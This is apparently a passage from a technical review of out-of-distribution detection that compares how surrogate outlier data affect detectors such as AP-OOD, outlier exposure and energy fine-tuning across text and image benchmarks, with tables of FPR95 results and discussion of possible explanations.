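Hofmann and colleagues vary both the amount of surrogate text and the test outliers. Their detector, AP-OOD, keeps the language model fixed and scores a text using a learned weighting of its token features. It works with or without surrogate text.

For a news summarization model, detection improved as the number of surrogate texts from C4 increased from 0 to 10,000. With 10,000 surrogates, the average FPR95 over four test sets was 0.11%, compared with 4.67% for AP-OOD without surrogates. C4 comes from a web crawl, so it may well contain articles much like the test outliers, which included two sets of news articles.

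The results for English-to-French translation were much less uniform. The surrogates came from ParaCrawl, another collection of web text. The table gives FPR95 for AP-OOD and for the methods that Ye and colleagues used, all based on features of the input text.

| Test outliers | AP-OOD, no surrogates | AP-OOD, surrogates | Deep SVDD, no surrogates | Deep SAD, surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koran | 91.1% | 11.6% | 96.1% | 20.1% |
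| Subtitles | 66.4% | 29.3% | 74.6% | 39.0% |
| Computing | 21.9% | 16.9% | 46.3% | 17.4% |
| News (2014) | 95.1% | 63.2% | 98.8% | 71.0% |
| Medical | 61.6% | 79.8% | 68.9% | 81.6% |
| Law | 89.2% | 95.9% | 91.5% | 96.0% |

With the same surrogates, detection of the Koran became nearly perfect, but medical and legal texts became harder to detect. Both methods show this pattern, so the cause is probably the relation between the surrogate and test texts rather than a quirk of one detector. AP-OOD's average over all eight test sets improved, falling from 75.25% to 49.40%, so the average doesn't reveal the two failures. AUROC doesn't reveal the failure on medical texts either, because it rose slightly there.

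The tuning was fair in that Hofmann and colleagues chose settings on held-out surrogates rather than test outliers. They did this even for the version without surrogates, so that baseline is not entirely independent of ParaCrawl. They warn that the learned boundary may not suit the task if the surrogates differ from the outliers encountered in use. The medical and legal results are consistent with this warning, but confirming it would require measuring the distance from ParaCrawl to each test set.

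Surrogate outliers for an image detector can be words instead of images. *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) uses a language model to generate names of possible outlier classes, and the detector checks whether an image matches one of them. With 100 names and a weight of 0.5, the average FPR95 over four test sets fell from 42.77% to 31.68%. FPR95 fell from 37.59% to 18.63% on scenes from the SUN collection but rose from 57.85% to 62.16% on textures.

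Increasing the weight of the surrogate names from 0 to 1 worsened FPR95 on textures from 57.22% to 72.89%. Perhaps the language model mostly produced names of objects, which would leave textures uncovered. Using 300 names instead of 100 barely changed the average, as one would expect if the added names were of the same kind.

### The same surrogates with different training

*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* keeps the surrogates and test outliers fixed and changes the training method. The ID data are pictures of apple leaves, either healthy or with one of four diseases. The surrogates are 1,600 images from ImageNet-O, a collection of pictures that ImageNet classifiers tend to misclassify with high confidence. The table gives FPR95 on three test sets not used in training.

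| Training method | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, no outliers | 100% | 94.2% | 100% |
| Separate yes-or-no output for each class, no outliers | 90.4% | 66.0% | 74.5% |
| Outlier exposure | 55.1% | 27.6% | 84.7% |
| Energy fine-tuning | 30.6% | 23.1% | 21.2% |
| Explicit outlier class | 0% | 0% | 0.1% |

Energy fine-tuning trains a score based on the size of all the class outputs before the softmax. It used the same surrogates as outlier exposure but missed only a quarter as many flowers. With an explicit outlier class, the network missed almost none. Distances between the original images are the same in every row, so they cannot explain these differences. Distances between features could differ, because each method changes the features.

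On flowers, outlier exposure even did worse than a classifier that had separate outputs and was trained without outliers. The choice of baseline can therefore affect whether the surrogates seem to help.

The exact figures deserve some caution. Each method's results come from the best configuration found in a small search over training settings. The networks with an outlier class were trained from ImageNet weights, while outlier exposure fine-tuned an already trained classifier. The paper also gives two AUROC values for the ordinary classifier on flowers, 0.415 and 0.58. They add up to 0.995, so one of them may come from a score with its sign reversed.

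### When a few outliers are enough

Liznerski (2022) reported in *Exposing Outlier Exposure* that, for anomaly detection on ImageNet, classifiers trained to separate normal images from relatively few random photographs outperformed the best earlier methods. One well-chosen outlier was enough for an AUROC of 79.3%. A bound based on coverage would instead suggest that detectors need many surrogates when the test outliers are varied.

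At this score, the detector still ranks about one in five pairs of normal and anomalous images in the wrong order. The result also depends on a well-chosen image, and a developer without test outliers cannot pick the best image by its test results. Liznerski found that methods which mainly model the normal class were less sensitive to the choice of outliers than standard classifiers.

Later results support the same conclusion. In the summarization experiments of Hofmann and colleagues, three of the four methods detected Reddit posts and chat dialogues almost perfectly with eight surrogates. These outliers were easy to detect, since AP-OOD caught practically all of them without surrogates. Lau and colleagues had already found that adding one synthetic anomaly per thousand real training inputs helped greatly with network attacks.

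### Possible explanations

Good pretrained features would explain much of this. Liznerski found that CLIP's features gave state-of-the-art results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with no training samples. In the plant study, the ordinary classifier started from ImageNet weights. The distance from an image to its five nearest training images in this network's feature space separated flowers from leaves with an AUROC of 0.81, far better than the softmax score. The features already contained the necessary information, so training on the surrogates only had to make the network use it. A simple rule on top of good features needs few examples, in line with the theory for classes of small VC dimension. But pretraining cannot be the whole explanation, because Lau and colleagues' network for detecting attacks had no comparable pretrained features.

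Benchmarks may also make the surrogates look more useful than they are. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that networks trained with outliers from another dataset rely too much on superficial differences between datasets and too little on what the pictures show. A detector could then do well on any test set that doesn't look like the ID dataset, whatever classes it contains. The loss of accuracy on STL-10, CINIC-10 and corrupted images fits this account, as does Abrahao's finding that detection of Tiny ImageNet got worse when the surrogates were scenes instead of images from ImageNet.

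Plain outlier exposure can do badly even when the ID data and the surrogate outliers share a source, as it did in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, where both came from ImageNet.

The remaining possibility is that detectors flag unfamiliar inputs by default, so surrogates need only strengthen this tendency. The nearly perfect results with an outlier class in the plant study fit this explanation, since the network seems to have learned to tell apple leaves from everything else. The network with cups and skyscrapers as outliers did not learn an equally general rule, perhaps because it saw only two kinds of outliers and its inliers included things as different as keyboards and porcupines.

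The boots are the clearest case against such a default. Deep SVDD, trained without any anomalies, flagged 92% of them, while Deep SAD, the same kind of model trained with shirts as surrogate outliers, flagged only 29%. A developer who tested Deep SAD only on shirts would have seen only improvement.
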